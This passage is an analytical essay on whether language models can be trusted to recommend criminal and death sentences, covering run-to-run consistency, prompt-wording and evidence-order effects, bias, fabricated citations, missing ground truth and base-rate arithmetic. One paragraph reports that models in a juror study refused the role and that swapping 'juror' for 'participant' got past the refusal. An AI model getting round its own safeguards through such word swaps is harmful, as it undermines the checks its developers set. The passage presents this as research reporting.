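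Still, the studies that looked directly at sentences found the models fairly steady. *Comparing AI and Human judges* (2026), a pilot study on real cases, reports that the models' predicted sentences were consistent between runs and between models, and correlated strongly with the courts' actual sentences. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), researchers gave two invented cases, one of rape and one of violence, to GPT, Gemini and Claude and to 123 retired judges. The models' sentences varied significantly less than the judges' did. This is good evidence for the advocates because it compares the models directly with judges.

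The same study also suggests that models can be more accurate than judges, because every model's sentences were closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were. This result is weaker, because treating the judges' average as the correct answer assumes that the average has no bias and counts only the judges' noise as error. A program that always returned the average would get a perfect score. The researchers acknowledge that nobody knows the correct sentence and call their benchmark a minimal one.

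A model that gives consistent prison terms may still be inconsistent when choosing between life and death. If it proposes eight years in one run and nine in the next, most people would call it consistent. But there is no middle value between life and death, and a slight shift in the model's scores can change its answer from one to the other.

Models released in 2026 can give the same wrong answer every time. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) tested several systems on 30 items drawn from legal documents, running each item twelve times. OpenAI's Astra gave the same answer all twelve times on 28 items, but six of those answers were wrong. Anthropic's Sonnet did so on only 25 items, but just one of those answers was wrong. A court that tested only for repeatability would have preferred Astra, and taking a vote among Astra's runs would not have corrected any of the six errors.

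### Rewording the prompt

Voting and fixed settings reduce random variation between runs, but they don't remove differences caused by the wording of the prompt. For example, two clerks might summarise the same murder in slightly different words, and the model might recommend death in 60% of runs on one summary and 40% on the other. Taking the majority of five runs would move these figures further apart, to 68% and 32%. With 101 runs, they would be about 98% and 2%.

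Lowering the temperature has the same effect. If the penalty depends on a single draw, reducing the temperature from 1 to 0.2 changes probabilities of 60% and 40% to about 88% and 12%. At zero, the first summary always produces death and the second always produces life, so each clerk could test one summary a thousand times and conclude that the tool was perfectly consistent.

Computer scientists have measured the consistency of models' answers most thoroughly in models that grade text. They call these "LLM (large language model) judges", though they have nothing to do with courts. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) confirms that sending the same prompt repeatedly and rewording it test different kinds of stability, and that a model can improve on one while getting worse on the other.

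To isolate the effect of rewording, a researcher has to know how often a model agrees with itself when the wording stays the same. *JudgeSense* (2026) measured this baseline for 25 models and 880 items. Rewording reduced agreement below the baseline on all four tasks, though the loss was large enough to matter in practice on only two. The largest loss, 0.181, came on the task where models had to place something on a scale, and the next largest was 0.057. Choosing the length of a prison term also means placing something on a scale, so the result suggests that rewording a case could change the sentence, although grading text is a very different task.

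*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found larger losses. It measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Averaged over five models, including the old GPT-4o and the more recent Kimi K2.5, agreement on whether an answer kept to its source fell from about 0.89 to 0.69 when the instructions were worded differently. Agreement on the overall quality of a conversation fell from about 0.90 to 0.26. Wording mattered least where the model could check an answer against a text and most where the standard was loose, as it is when a death sentence requires "special reasons".

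The most detailed tests on legal questions are in *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026), in which three American law professors, Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein, reran experiments by people who favour using language models to interpret contracts and statutes. One experiment concerned a prenuptial agreement that measured the length of a marriage up to the day a spouse filed for divorce. The wife had filed, withdrawn, and filed again years later, and millions of dollars depended on which filing counted. In the original experiment, results from an OpenAI model favoured the word "second" over "first" by more than 100 to 1. OpenAI had withdrawn that version by the time the professors reran the experiment, and results from its successor favoured "first" by more than 2 to 1.

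The successor's preference also depended on grammar. When the sentence began "the ___ filing", it was twice as likely to choose "first" as "second". When the sentence mentioned "the date of the ___ filing", it was five times as likely to choose "second" as "first". When given a multiple-choice question, GPT-3.5 chose option A with a probability of 91%, whichever answer the researchers had listed there. Claude 3 Sonnet behaved similarly.

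The order of the options had little effect on somewhat newer models, but the names affected their answers. GPT-4 Turbo committed at once to the second filing 18% of the time when the spouse who filed was Jennie and the one who paid was Mark, and 49% of the time when the names were swapped. GPT-4o showed a similar gap, with 24% and 47%.

Before the *Deleon* case, Judge Newsom had asked ChatGPT whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping". In another test, Grimmelmann and colleagues put his questions to a version of GPT-3.5 a thousand times, then did the same with the questions reworded in casual English ("whats landscaping mean?").

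| Wording | Yes | No | No clear answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge Newsom's | 12.4% | 7.8% | 79.8% |
| Casual | 6.6% | 42.4% | 51.0% |

Among the runs that gave a definite answer, the majority said "yes" to the judge's wording and "no" to a less carefully typed version. A thousand runs made each result precise, but the results still disagreed. These were civil disputes, and the models in the landscaping test are several generations old, so the results are weak evidence about the systems on sale in late 2026. They show that many runs cannot make up for testing only one wording.

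Mesch (2026), in *The effect of prompt framing on AI-generated sentencing recommendations*, gave Copilot, Gemini, GPT, Grok, Mistral and Perplexity a case of aggravated assault between partners. The offender was male in one version and female in the other, and all other facts were the same. The systems consistently recommended lower sentences for the woman and rated her as less of a threat to the community. This is a clear failure, because the law tells courts to ignore the offender's sex. The bias runs in one direction, so running each prompt more often would only confirm it. The agreement among the six systems is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because Copilot and Perplexity have relied on other companies' models.

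A court might also change a model's answer just by changing the order of the evidence. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six real Polish criminal cases, simplified and translated into English. Each case had one passage that pointed to guilt and one that pointed to innocence. The researchers swapped the order of the passages, and in half the trials they also asked for a provisional rating after the first passage. Each model rated the probability of guilt from 1 to 10, across 720 trials for each style of prompt.

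GPT-4o's ratings clearly depended on the order of the evidence. GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, showed a weaker form of the same effect. Asking for a provisional rating also affected the final one, though not in the way it affects people. The researchers tried prompts that stressed legal expertise, careful thought or explicit reasons, but none reliably removed the problem. The original experiment, with Polish judges, prosecutors and defence lawyers, also found a strong order effect, so on this evidence a court could not claim that a model is worse than a lawyer. But a prosecutor usually speaks first at a trial, and a summary usually keeps the order of the trial, so any remaining effect would tend to push ratings in the same direction across cases.

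Running many differently worded prompts and averaging the results does address prompt sensitivity directly. It reduces the influence of any one phrase, but if the wordings all derive from the indictment, as the text in Taiwan's drafting tool was meant to, they will share its slant, and so will the average. Grimmelmann and colleagues add that a batch of poor prompts can all push a model towards the same irrelevant detail. A fairer version would let the prosecution and the defence each write some of the prompts. If the two sides' prompts produced different answers, the court would at least know that its result depended on who had described the case.

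### Four systems and a terrorism case

Chamadia's experiment, with its 19-year-old Iranian defendant in Delhi, is the published test closest to an actual capital sentencing. He modelled the crime on the 2008 attack on Mumbai, for which India hanged Ajmal Kasab, and made the offender as different from Kasab as he could. Kasab had been defiant, while the invented defendant, Zaid, had given the police detailed help. Zaid came from a poor family and had joined the group through a religious school, and a court-appointed psychiatrist confirmed that others had led him astray.

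The four systems gave somewhat different reasons for choosing life imprisonment on those facts. ChatGPT's reason was that stopping two attacks showed "moral reconstruction" and not mere willingness to talk. Gemini's answer relied on the burden of proof, since the prosecution had no evidence of misconduct in prison or of continuing ties to the group. Claude's answer went through all five *Machhi Singh* categories and cited eighteen precedents. NotebookLM's short answer depended mostly on the intelligence Zaid had supplied. When asked which single fact would be most likely to change its decision, every system named Zaid's cooperation.

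Changing his nationality altered neither the answers nor the reasons given for them. The other two changes, to his age and to the value of his information, switched all four answers to the death penalty.

Chamadia took one answer from each system for each version of the facts, so the experiment provides very little evidence about repeated runs. A model that recommends death in 30% of runs would recommend life in a single run 70% of the time. Chance is unlikely to explain the switches, however. If every answer had been a coin toss, four life sentences under the first set of facts and four death sentences under the second would occur only once in 256 attempts. The systems did respond to the changed facts, but nobody knows how consistently they would repeat either answer.

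Only the change of nationality tested prompt sensitivity, and the systems passed that test. An Indian court may weigh age and cooperation, and a judge might also see a man of 50 differently from a boy recruited at 16. The edit to his age removed two mitigating facts at once, his youth and his recruitment as a child, so the experiment cannot show which of them the systems responded to.

The result on cooperation is also hard to interpret. Chamadia changed this fact after each system had named it as the one that mattered most, and he does not say whether he started a new conversation for each version. If he continued the same conversation, each system's prompt included its own prediction, which would have made text contradicting that prediction less probable.

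Chamadia acknowledges most of the study's other limits. He used a single scenario and had no prosecutor or defence lawyer to dispute the facts. Two of the four systems belong to the same family, since NotebookLM runs on Gemini. He also chose the mitigating facts himself, and he accepts that the lenient first result may reflect that choice as much as anything in the models. He concludes that models should not sentence anyone in terrorism cases, but he would let them prompt judges with a checklist.

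He also warns that the same prompt may give a different answer six months later, though he did not test this. The withdrawn model in the prenuptial case shows that it can happen. Delays in capital cases are much longer than six months. In Dupare's case, fifteen years passed between the first death sentence and the order for a new hearing. If a model had recommended his sentence, the court probably could not have run the same version again.

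### Agreement between models

Four systems that reach the same result are not necessarily giving four independent opinions, because they have learned from much of the same text and may miss the same things. Researchers in Thailand could look for this in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), in which three trained examiners and 26 language models marked the same 15 answers to bar examination questions, using the same official marking rules and model answers.

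On some of the scripts, one examiner read the rules differently from the other two. The examiners' overall agreement was only 0.36, on a scale where 1 is perfect, while three of the strongest models of early 2026, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, reached 0.77. But none of the 26 models reproduced the lone examiner's reading on the disputed scripts, and 22 scored in or near the range the other two had used, so the panel of models made a contested question look settled.

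The lone examiner may have been wrong, and marking essays is very different from deciding who should die. But in a federal capital trial, a single juror who will not vote for death can prevent a death sentence. If a panel of models replaced or advised the jury and behaved like this one, dissent would tend to disappear along with the noise.

Models from different companies do not always agree, either. In *Michael Scott Is Not a Juror*, Harrington and Stillwell (2026) asked whether language models could predict how ordinary people react to a confession. American juries sometimes hear a confession by one defendant that also implicates another, and courts have argued for decades over whether removing the second defendant's name is enough to make this fair. The researchers recruited about 1,200 adults eligible for jury service and showed each of them one of four versions of a confession. The versions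 named the second defendant, left a blank in place of his name, called him "the other person", or implicated him only by inference. Participants rated from 0 to 10 how much the confession increased their likelihood of finding him guilty of robbery.

GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 then rated the same confessions. For each human participant, the researchers gave each model that person's sex, ethnicity, politics, income and education, and asked it to answer as that person would. GPT-4.1's ratings were off by 2.52 points on average, Gemini's by 2.93 and Claude's by 3.36. The participants differed from the average of their group by 2.03 points. The researchers conclude that even the best model was less consistent than real jurors.

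That comparison understates how well the models did. Giving the group's average every time would have missed by about 2.03 points, which is close to the best possible without knowing more about each person. Judging by the usual shape of such ratings, two people picked at random would probably differ by nearly three points. GPT-4.1's answers were therefore closer to people's ratings than those ratings would have been to one another.

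The models' tendency to rate too high or too low is more worrying. GPT-4.1 was almost exactly right on average, but Claude rated the confessions 2.34 points too low and Gemini 0.81 points too high. A court's choice between Claude and Gemini would have changed the rating of the same evidence by more than three points on a ten-point scale. Running either model again would not have revealed its error. The researchers also trained an open model on their own human data and report much better results, so training can close part of the gap where good human answers exist.

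In their early trials, older versions of the models often refused to act as a juror on the grounds that this would be legal advice, and Claude refused most of the time. Replacing the single word "juror" with "participant" was often enough to get an answer. When allowed to invent their own jurors, the models produced a 102-year-old marine biologist who also worked as a DJ, and Michael Scott, the manager in the television comedy *The Office*.

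### Fidelity to the case file

A model can give the same sentence every time and still base it on facts that are not in the case file. The best-known errors are invented citations. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited decisions ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, has since kept a public database of court decisions that deal with such fabrications, which held hundreds of cases from around the world by the end of 2025.

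In September 2026 the problem appeared in a New Mexico murder appeal, in a brief with invented witnesses. Invented witnesses are harder to detect than invented precedents. A judge can look up a citation in a few minutes, but someone has to go through the trial record to find out that nobody gave a particular piece of testimony.

All of these cases involve lawyers' filings, and they show that a trained professional with a duty to check a fluent text can miss false content in it. They do not show that a court has punished anyone on the basis of invented facts. The number of cases is also not an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers have prepared with a language model without such a mistake.

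Retrieval reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. In 2024, Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford and Yale tested research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters that use retrieval, and found false or misleading content in 17% to 33% of the answers. The products have changed since then.

A model can also make errors when it has been given the right document. *From Judgments to Issues* compared two runs of one model with two human experts who had read the same judgments. The experts' lists of the legal issues in each judgment had an overlap score of 88.1%, where 100% would be identical, and the lists from the model's two runs scored 78.3%. The gap was much wider for the sources that the judgment cited for each issue, with 97.1% for the experts and 73.2% for the model. Much of the difference between the model and the experts therefore came from the model's variation between runs.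 Combining several runs might reduce that variation.

A list that changes between runs is a serious matter at a sentencing hearing, because one run may leave out a mitigating factor. A sentence-by-sentence check like Learned Hand's may catch an invented witness, but it can't catch an omission. Every sentence in a summary of a long file may be true even if the summary leaves out a hospital record from the defendant's childhood.

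Chamadia's experiment could not have exposed this weakness, because each system received a short statement of agreed facts with the mitigating evidence already picked out.

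## Can anyone test whether a model's death sentences are right?

A model can propose the same penalty on every run, get every fact right, and still propose the wrong penalty. To measure how often that happens, a tester needs known correct answers, called ground truth, to compare with the model's output. It is doubtful that anyone has these for death sentences, though they are easy to get for a spam filter because a person can look at each message.

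### Why past sentences are not an answer key

The objection runs as follows:

1. To measure whether a model's sentences are right, a tester needs cases with a known right sentence.
2. Court records show which sentence a court imposed, not which sentence the offender deserved.
3. A model that agrees with past sentences may therefore still be wrong.

Data scientists have defended each step, but they wrote about other legal and official decisions, so applying their work to death sentences is an inference.

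*Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan, 2024) argues that a legal task is easy to test when it has a clear correct answer and the software has access to the information that matters. Sorting requests for legal help by area of law meets both conditions. Drafting a legal filing has no single correct answer, because good lawyers would choose different strategies. Capital sentencing meets neither condition well, because the law assigns no weights to the factors and the file may lack the most important evidence, as Dupare's did.

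Experts can sometimes identify a bad judgment even when there is no single correct one. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), researchers had several models take the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal, which hears disputes over public contracts. The models' written judgments at first looked valid to the official examiners, but they gave every one zero for its use of legal provisions and high marks for style. The examiners worked from agreed criteria, however, and there are none for how heavily a neglected childhood should be weighed against a double murder.

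The second step is an example of what *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) calls "target-construct mismatch", where the data measure something other than what people care about. In capital cases, even the recorded sentence often changes. The Death Penalty Information Center (2026) reports that the most likely outcome of an American death sentence is that a court overturns it and the prisoner receives a lesser one. A developer would have to choose whether to treat the original sentence or the later one as correct. Clemency makes this choice harder. The Center reports that in November 2026 California's governor commuted the death sentences of all 548 people on the state's death row because he opposes executions in general, so a developer could learn nothing from the commutations about what any of the 548 deserved.

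Judges also pursue different aims, and a sentence that is right for one aim may be wrong for another. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Assault Sentence Prediction in New Zealand* (2022) points out that a sentence may serve to deter, to protect the public or to punish, so judges unsurprisingly differ on similar cases.

If the right sentence is whichever one a lawful court imposes after a fair hearing, past sentences are correct by definition, but a model's output is not, because it isn't a court's decision. Dasha Pruss and Jessie Allen similarly argue that using models to find the ordinary meaning of a law replaces a judge's determination with a prediction of many people's opinions, according to the summary of their view in the Berkman Klein Center's *Against AI Jurisprudence* (2025).

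If courts can be wrong, a model's agreement with them is weak evidence that its sentences are right. Suppose courts choose correctly between life and death in 80% of cases, and a model agrees with them in 90%. If all the disagreements are in cases the courts got wrong, the model is right 90% of the time. If they are all in cases the courts got right, it is right only 70% of the time. A model that always agreed with the courts would be right 80% of the time, because it would repeat all their mistakes. A tester who measured the 90% agreement could not calculate any of these accuracy figures, because nobody knows how often courts are right.

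A model's death sentences can be partly tested. Some death sentences are plainly unlawful, such as one imposed in the United States for a crime committed at 17, and a tester can check that a model never proposes them. Passing such a test rules out some errors, but most of the difficulty lies in cases where the law permits either death or a lesser sentence.

### What an accuracy score measures

In *Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) connected Qwen3-8B, a small open language model, to searchable collections of Chinese statutes, legal books, past judgments and local sentencing guidelines. They then trained it to predict prison terms, mainly by rewarding it for agreeing with the court. A prediction counted as agreement if it fell in the same band as the court's sentence, out of ten bands ranging from six months or less to more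 than ten years.

The finished system matched the court's sentencing band in 46% of cases from one collection and 44% from another, the best result of any method tested. An older method based on word counts scored 42% and 33%. Qwen3-8B on its own, answering directly, scored 11% and 15%, close to guessing.

The test checks whether the proposed sentence falls in the same range as the court's, so a score of 46% doesn't mean that the other 54% of the proposed sentences were unjust. A proposal of ten months counts as a miss if the court imposed eight, because a boundary falls at nine, but a proposal of twenty years counts as a success if the court imposed eleven. The system also scores higher for repeating a judge's mistake than for correcting it.

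In one example, a man called Deng defrauded someone of 50,000 yuan in Hunan province, confessed and paid the money back. The court sentenced him to three years, and the system proposed the same sentence. A competing system proposed one to two years because it missed a Hunan guideline that classes 50,000 yuan as a "huge" amount. The test is useful because it shows that the first system found and applied the local rule, but it can't show that Deng deserved three years.

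These scores also don't bear directly on capital cases, because Chen and colleagues removed every death sentence and life sentence from the larger collection before they used it. *JPO* (2026) describes another example of training on agreement, in which the reward rises as a model's statutes, charges and sentence approach the court's. This design defines the court's decision as the right answer.

Many published scores do not measure prediction. Kapoor and colleagues cite a review by Masha Medvedeva and Pauline McBride, which found that only 12 of 171 papers claiming to predict court decisions did so. Many of the others used text from the final judgment as input, and that text contained the verdict. A language model may also have learned a published case during training, so a test on *Bachan Singh* might measure only its memory of the case. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that systems that predict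 judgments should not make decisions or give decision-makers final recommendations.

### Asking people for better labels

A developer who distrusts court records could pay people to read case files and label them again, but their labels would depend on the question they were asked. In the MIT-led study *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested this with four invented rules: a dress code, a school meal policy, a rule about dogs in apartment buildings and guidelines for online comments.

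For each rule, the researchers collected 2,000 photographs or comments. One group of people answered three factual questions about each item, such as whether a dog looked aggressive, without seeing the rule. If someone answered yes to any of the three, the researchers recorded a violation. Labels produced this way are called descriptive labels. Another group read the rule and decided whether each item broke it. Twenty people from each group judged each item.

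People who knew the rule found fewer violations, though logically the results should have matched. The share who found a violation differed between the groups by about 10 percentage points on average for clothing and comments, and by about 20 for meals and dogs. The researchers suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a mistake could harm someone, but did not test this explanation.

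The researchers then trained models on each set of labels. In all four settings, models trained on descriptive labels wrongly reported violations more often than those trained on direct judgments, making them harsher than the people whose decisions they were supposed to reproduce. Using descriptive labels reduced accuracy by as much as discarding at least half of the training data.

MIT's news release, reprinted as *When AI Plays Judge* (Zewe, 2023), suggested that such models could lead to longer criminal sentences. That goes beyond the evidence, since the participants were online workers and none of the items was a criminal case. A model trained on answers to "was this murder especially cruel?" would plausibly find cruelty too often. But every feature in the study counted against the item, whereas remorse and duress count in a defendant's favour. People who don't know what depends on their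 answers might find those more readily too, so the net effect on death recommendations could go either way.

Balagopalan and colleagues recommend collecting direct judgments from people who know the rule and work under good conditions. For capital cases this would be better than descriptive labels, but the developer would still have to decide whom to ask. American courts exclude people from capital juries if they would never vote for death. A Gallup poll reported in the Death Penalty Information Center's *The Death Penalty in 2025* (2025) found that 44% of the public oppose the death penalty, so a panel selected like a capital jury would probably produce more death labels than one drawn from the whole public.

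### How a 90% accurate model can be wrong half the time

Even with perfect labels, a model with high accuracy can wrongly recommend death in many cases. Suppose that 1,000 defendants are eligible for a death sentence and 100 of them meet the legal standard for it. The base rate, or share of cases that meet the standard, is 10%. Suppose also that the model is right 90% of the time, both for defendants who meet the standard and for those who don't.

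| | Defendants who meet the standard | Defendants who do not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model recommends death | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| Model recommends life | 10 | 810 | 820 |

Half of the 180 death recommendations are wrong. The model makes mistakes about only a tenth of the 900 defendants who should live, but that is 90 people, as many as it correctly recommends for death. A program that always recommended life would also be right in 900 cases out of 1,000. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, make the same point about reoffending: if fewer than 5% of people reoffend, a model that always predicts no reoffending is right more than 95% of the time.

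In general, if b is the base rate and r is the share of cases that the model gets right in each group, then

share of death recommendations that are right = br / (br + (1 − b)(1 − r))

With r still at 90%, the share of death recommendations that are right rises from 32% when the base rate b is 5% to 88% when b is 45%.

Prosecutors sought death against 51 people in 2025, and jurors sent fewer than half of them to death row, according to The Marshall Project (2025). This may make the higher figure look more realistic for American juries, but it shows what juries chose, not how many defendants met the standard. Prosecutors had also already selected those defendants from a much larger number of eligible ones, so a model used earlier in the process would face a lower base rate. Even at 45%, about one death recommendation in eight would be wrong.

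### How many cases would a test need?

Suppose a court wanted 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of a model's death recommendations were wrong. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases would be 0.99ⁿ. This falls to 5% when

n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298

The court would therefore need to see about 300 death recommendations checked against known answers without a mistake. If testers found one mistake, they would need about 475 cases to support the same claim, and if they found two, about 630.

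*Executions Rose In 2024 As Death Penalty Support Wanes* (Poggio, 2025) reports that American courts imposed 21 death sentences in 2023 and 26 in 2024. The Death Penalty Information Center counts 23 in 2025, and there were 12 in the first half of 2026. At about 25 a year, 300 new cases would take twelve years to accumulate, and the developer would have replaced the model many times by then. According to PBS, the number peaked at 316 in 1996, so that year alone would have supplied enough cases.

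Testers could use the thousands of old cases, but few of them have a known right answer, and many of the judgments may already be in the model's training data. Testers could also invent as many cases as they need, but somebody would have to decide the right penalty for each one.

With 23 death sentences a year, even a target error rate of 1% would allow about one wrong death sentence every four years.

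### Predictions of dangerousness

Predictions of future violence look easier to test than other parts of the capital decision, because later events can prove them wrong. Under Texas law, jurors must decide whether the defendant would probably commit violent crimes that would be "a continuing threat to society", and *Bachan Singh* lists the likelihood of future violence among the relevant circumstances.

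People disagree about whether predictions of a defendant's future conduct belong in sentencing. *Forks Over Knives* (2020) contrasts those who see punishment as a way of preventing crime with retributivists, who hold that blame depends on past choices, not future conduct. An accurate prediction would be useful on the first view but irrelevant on the second.

The leading American case is *Barefoot v. Estelle* (1983). A Texas jury had convicted Thomas Barefoot of murdering a police officer. At the penalty hearing, two psychiatrists who had never examined him testified that he would be violent again, and one of them, James Grigson, put the chance at "one hundred percent and absolute". The American Psychiatric Association told the Supreme Court that such long-term predictions were wrong about two times out of three. The court allowed the testimony anyway, reasoning that opposing experts and cross-examination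 would help the jury separate good predictions from bad, and Texas executed Barefoot in 1984.

Follow-up studies have found that predictions of dangerousness in capital cases are often wrong. In 1989, James Marquart, Sheldon Ekland-Olson and Jonathan Sorensen studied Texas prisoners whom juries had judged dangerous but who later left death row. Most committed no serious violence in prison, and they behaved much like murderers who had received life sentences. In 2004 the Texas Defender Service, which represents people on death row, traced 155 prisoners whom prosecution experts had called dangerous. Only eight, or 5%, had committed an assault that caused more than minor injury. Some of the 155 were in strict custody and had few opportunities for violence, so that figure understates what they might have done elsewhere. But in 2009 Mark Cunningham, Sorensen and Thomas Reidy found that federal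 capital jurors predicted prison violence no better than chance.

All these studies share a gap that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the selective label problem. Researchers can see whether people reoffend only if the decision left them able to. If a model predicts violence and the state executes the prisoner, nobody can ever show that the prediction was wrong.

Mallari, Adebayo and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models*, compared language models with people and with COMPAS. They gave GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 90B and Mistral NeMo short descriptions of 1,000 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and asked whether each would commit another crime within two years. Online workers had answered the same question in an earlier study. Police records showed new arrests for 47.6% of the defendants.

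All three models predicted reoffending more often than it occurred, while people and COMPAS came close to the true rate. None of the models was more accurate than the people or COMPAS, though on average they trailed COMPAS by less than two percentage points. That is quite impressive for models with no special training for the task, but COMPAS is right only about 65% of the time. Adding people's predictions and COMPAS scores to the prompt improved the models' accuracy. So did attaching a blank placeholder photograph, even though it contained no information about the defendant.

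The models are now old, and newer ones may do better. A more lasting problem is that the test uses arrests as its ground truth, which misses undetected crimes and counts some people who did nothing. The test also covered any crime within two years, mostly by people who were free, whereas a capital jury usually chooses between death and decades in prison.

Serious violence in prison is much rarer, so the problem of base rates applies again. Suppose 5% of 1,000 prisoners would commit a serious assault, and a model were right 65% of the time both for them and for the rest. It would label about 365 people dangerous, but only about 33 of them would commit a serious assault, so more than nine in ten of its warnings would be false. The 5% comes from one advocacy group's study, but most of the warnings would still be false if the true figure were twice as high.

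### Wrongful death sentences and shared errors

A court can release a prisoner whose sentence was too long, though it cannot give back the extra years served. After an execution, it can only correct the record. Testing a new system by using it and fixing its mistakes is therefore much harder to defend for death sentences than for fines.

The best evidence on how often death sentences are wrong concerns guilt, which does have a true answer. Samuel Gross and colleagues (2014) studied 7,482 people sentenced to death in the United States between 1973 and 2004. Courts or governors had exonerated 117 of them, or 1.6%. But most exonerations happen while a prisoner faces execution, when lawyers and courts examine the case most closely, and many prisoners are moved from death row to a life sentence. The researchers therefore estimated how many would have been exonerated if everyone had stayed on death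 row, using survival analysis, a method medical statisticians use when patients drop out of a study. Their estimate was 4.1%, with a range of 2.8% to 5.2%, which they called a conservative estimate of the share who were innocent.

If the rate that Gross and colleagues estimated still held, about one of the 23 people sentenced to death in 2025 would be innocent. It may not hold, because prosecutors now seek death in fewer cases and DNA testing is better. The estimate also leaves out guilty people who should have received life. Nobody can count them, because there is no ground truth about which sentence they should have received. A model that recommends a penalty after conviction would take the verdict as given, so it would not prevent wrongful convictions.

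Errors in death sentences can take decades to find. In July 2026 a Delaware judge ordered a certificate of innocence for Jermaine Wright, who was sentenced to death in 1992. He is the 203rd person exonerated from an American death row since 1973, according to the Death Penalty Information Center. Courts could consult a model in many cases before anyone discovered a mistake in one of them.

Errors are harder to detect when every court uses the same model. Suppose 100 courts each have a case with the same unusual feature, and each judge independently has a 5% chance of misreading it. About five courts will get it wrong, and an appeal court can compare their decisions with the other 95. Now suppose all 100 courts rely on one model, and there is a 5% chance that its training has led it to misread that feature every time. The expected number of errors is still five, but there is a 95% chance of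 none and a 5% chance that all 100 courts are wrong. If they are all wrong, an appeal court has no conflicting decisions to alert it to the error.

Kapoor and colleagues describe a similar failure in simpler software, the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score for pre-trial release that its developers based on 1.5 million cases from across the United States. In Cook County, Illinois, the rate of violent reoffending was a tenth of the rate in that data, so a score that suited the country as a whole was badly wrong there.

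People can spread errors too. Virginia's State Crime Commission is reviewing more than 7,000 cases linked to Mary Jane Burton, a forensic scientist who allegedly mishandled DNA evidence. They include the cases of eight men whom the state executed between 1986 and 1998. Indian courts likewise repeated the mistake in *Ravji* for years. One advantage of a shared model is that once someone finds a fault, the developer can correct it everywhere and a good log would identify the affected cases, though this helps only the prisoners who are still alive.

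### Nobody has validated judges and juries either

Supporters of machine sentencing can fairly reply that nobody has tested human sentencers against known correct answers. Judges and juries have no published error rate, and if the right penalty is unknowable, their choices can't be verified any more than a model's can. There is also good evidence that people judge badly. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review experiments in which judges neglected base rates and were swayed by irrelevant starting figures and the way a question was framed.

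Judges and models can be compared on bail decisions, because a released defendant either returns to court or does not. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) compared judges with a statistical model trained on past cases. In their simulations, the model's recommendations could have cut failures to appear and similar offences by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the jail population by up to 41.9% without any increase in these offences. Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025), however, found that the Public Safety Assessment made more errors than judges did and recommended cash bail for too many people. Neither system was a language model, and no similar comparison exists for the penalty in a capital case.

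The lack of ground truth does not prove that people are better than models at sentencing, since neither has been tested. Nor does it show that a model is good enough to replace people. Wang and colleagues would treat decision-making by prediction as illegitimate unless the developer explains how the system avoids the known flaws of this approach. Someone who applies the same standard to juries may coherently conclude that no one should impose death sentences, but that conclusion does not support using a model.

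Courts could still test models on smaller tasks with checkable answers. The US Social Security Administration uses software that flags draft decisions that fail to address a medical condition in the claim. Kapoor and colleagues cite this as a good use because all the relevant information is in the documents. A similar tool could check whether a capital judgment had dealt with every mitigating factor the defence raised. Lawyers could verify each answer against the file in an afternoon, even if they disagreed about whether the defendant deserved to die.

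## Do models treat defendants equally?

Testers can check whether a model treats like cases alike even though there is no agreed set of correct death sentences to compare its answers with. They usually write two versions of a case that differ only in something legally irrelevant, such as race, and compare the penalties the model gives. A model that fails this test might still be more consistent than a jury, so the comparison has to start with how people behave.

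### Race and the death penalty in Georgia

In 1978 a Georgia jury convicted Warren McCleskey, a Black man, of murdering a white police officer during a robbery, and recommended death. His lawyers later argued that race had affected who received death sentences in Georgia. They relied on a study by David Baldus, Charles Pulaski and George Woodworth of more than 2,000 murder cases from the 1970s. The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987) includes the study's main figures.

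| Defendant and victim | Prosecutor sought death | Death sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Black defendant, white victim | 70% | 22% |
| White defendant, white victim | 32% | 8% |
| White defendant, Black victim | 19% | 3% |
| Black defendant, Black victim | 15% | 1% |

The victim's race made a bigger difference than the defendant's. Defendants charged with killing white people received death sentences in 11% of cases, and those charged with killing Black people in 1%. Overall, 7% of white defendants and 4% of Black defendants received death sentences, but that comparison is misleading on its own because most of the Black defendants were charged with killing Black people, and those cases rarely ended in a death sentence.

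Because murders differ in severity, Baldus checked whether 230 other variables could explain the gap. In a calculation that adjusted for 39 of them, the odds of a death sentence were 4.3 times as high when the victim was white, and 1.1 times as high when the defendant was Black. Race mattered most in murders of middling severity, where jurors had a real choice. In those cases, 34.4% of defendants with white victims were sentenced to death, compared with 14.4% of those with Black victims. The effect of race disappeared in the worst murders, so a test that gives a language model only horrific cases could miss a serious bias.

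McCleskey lost by five votes to four. The U.S. Supreme Court held that he had to prove that the people who decided his own case had acted with a discriminatory purpose, and that a statewide pattern could not prove this. The majority reasoned that because sentencing depends on discretion, a court needs "exceptionally clear proof" before it infers that someone has abused it. The majority also worried that the same argument would spread to other penalties and other groups, and said McCleskey's side should take it to the legislature. Georgia executed him in 1991. Justice Lewis Powell, who wrote the opinion, later told his biographer that he would change his vote.

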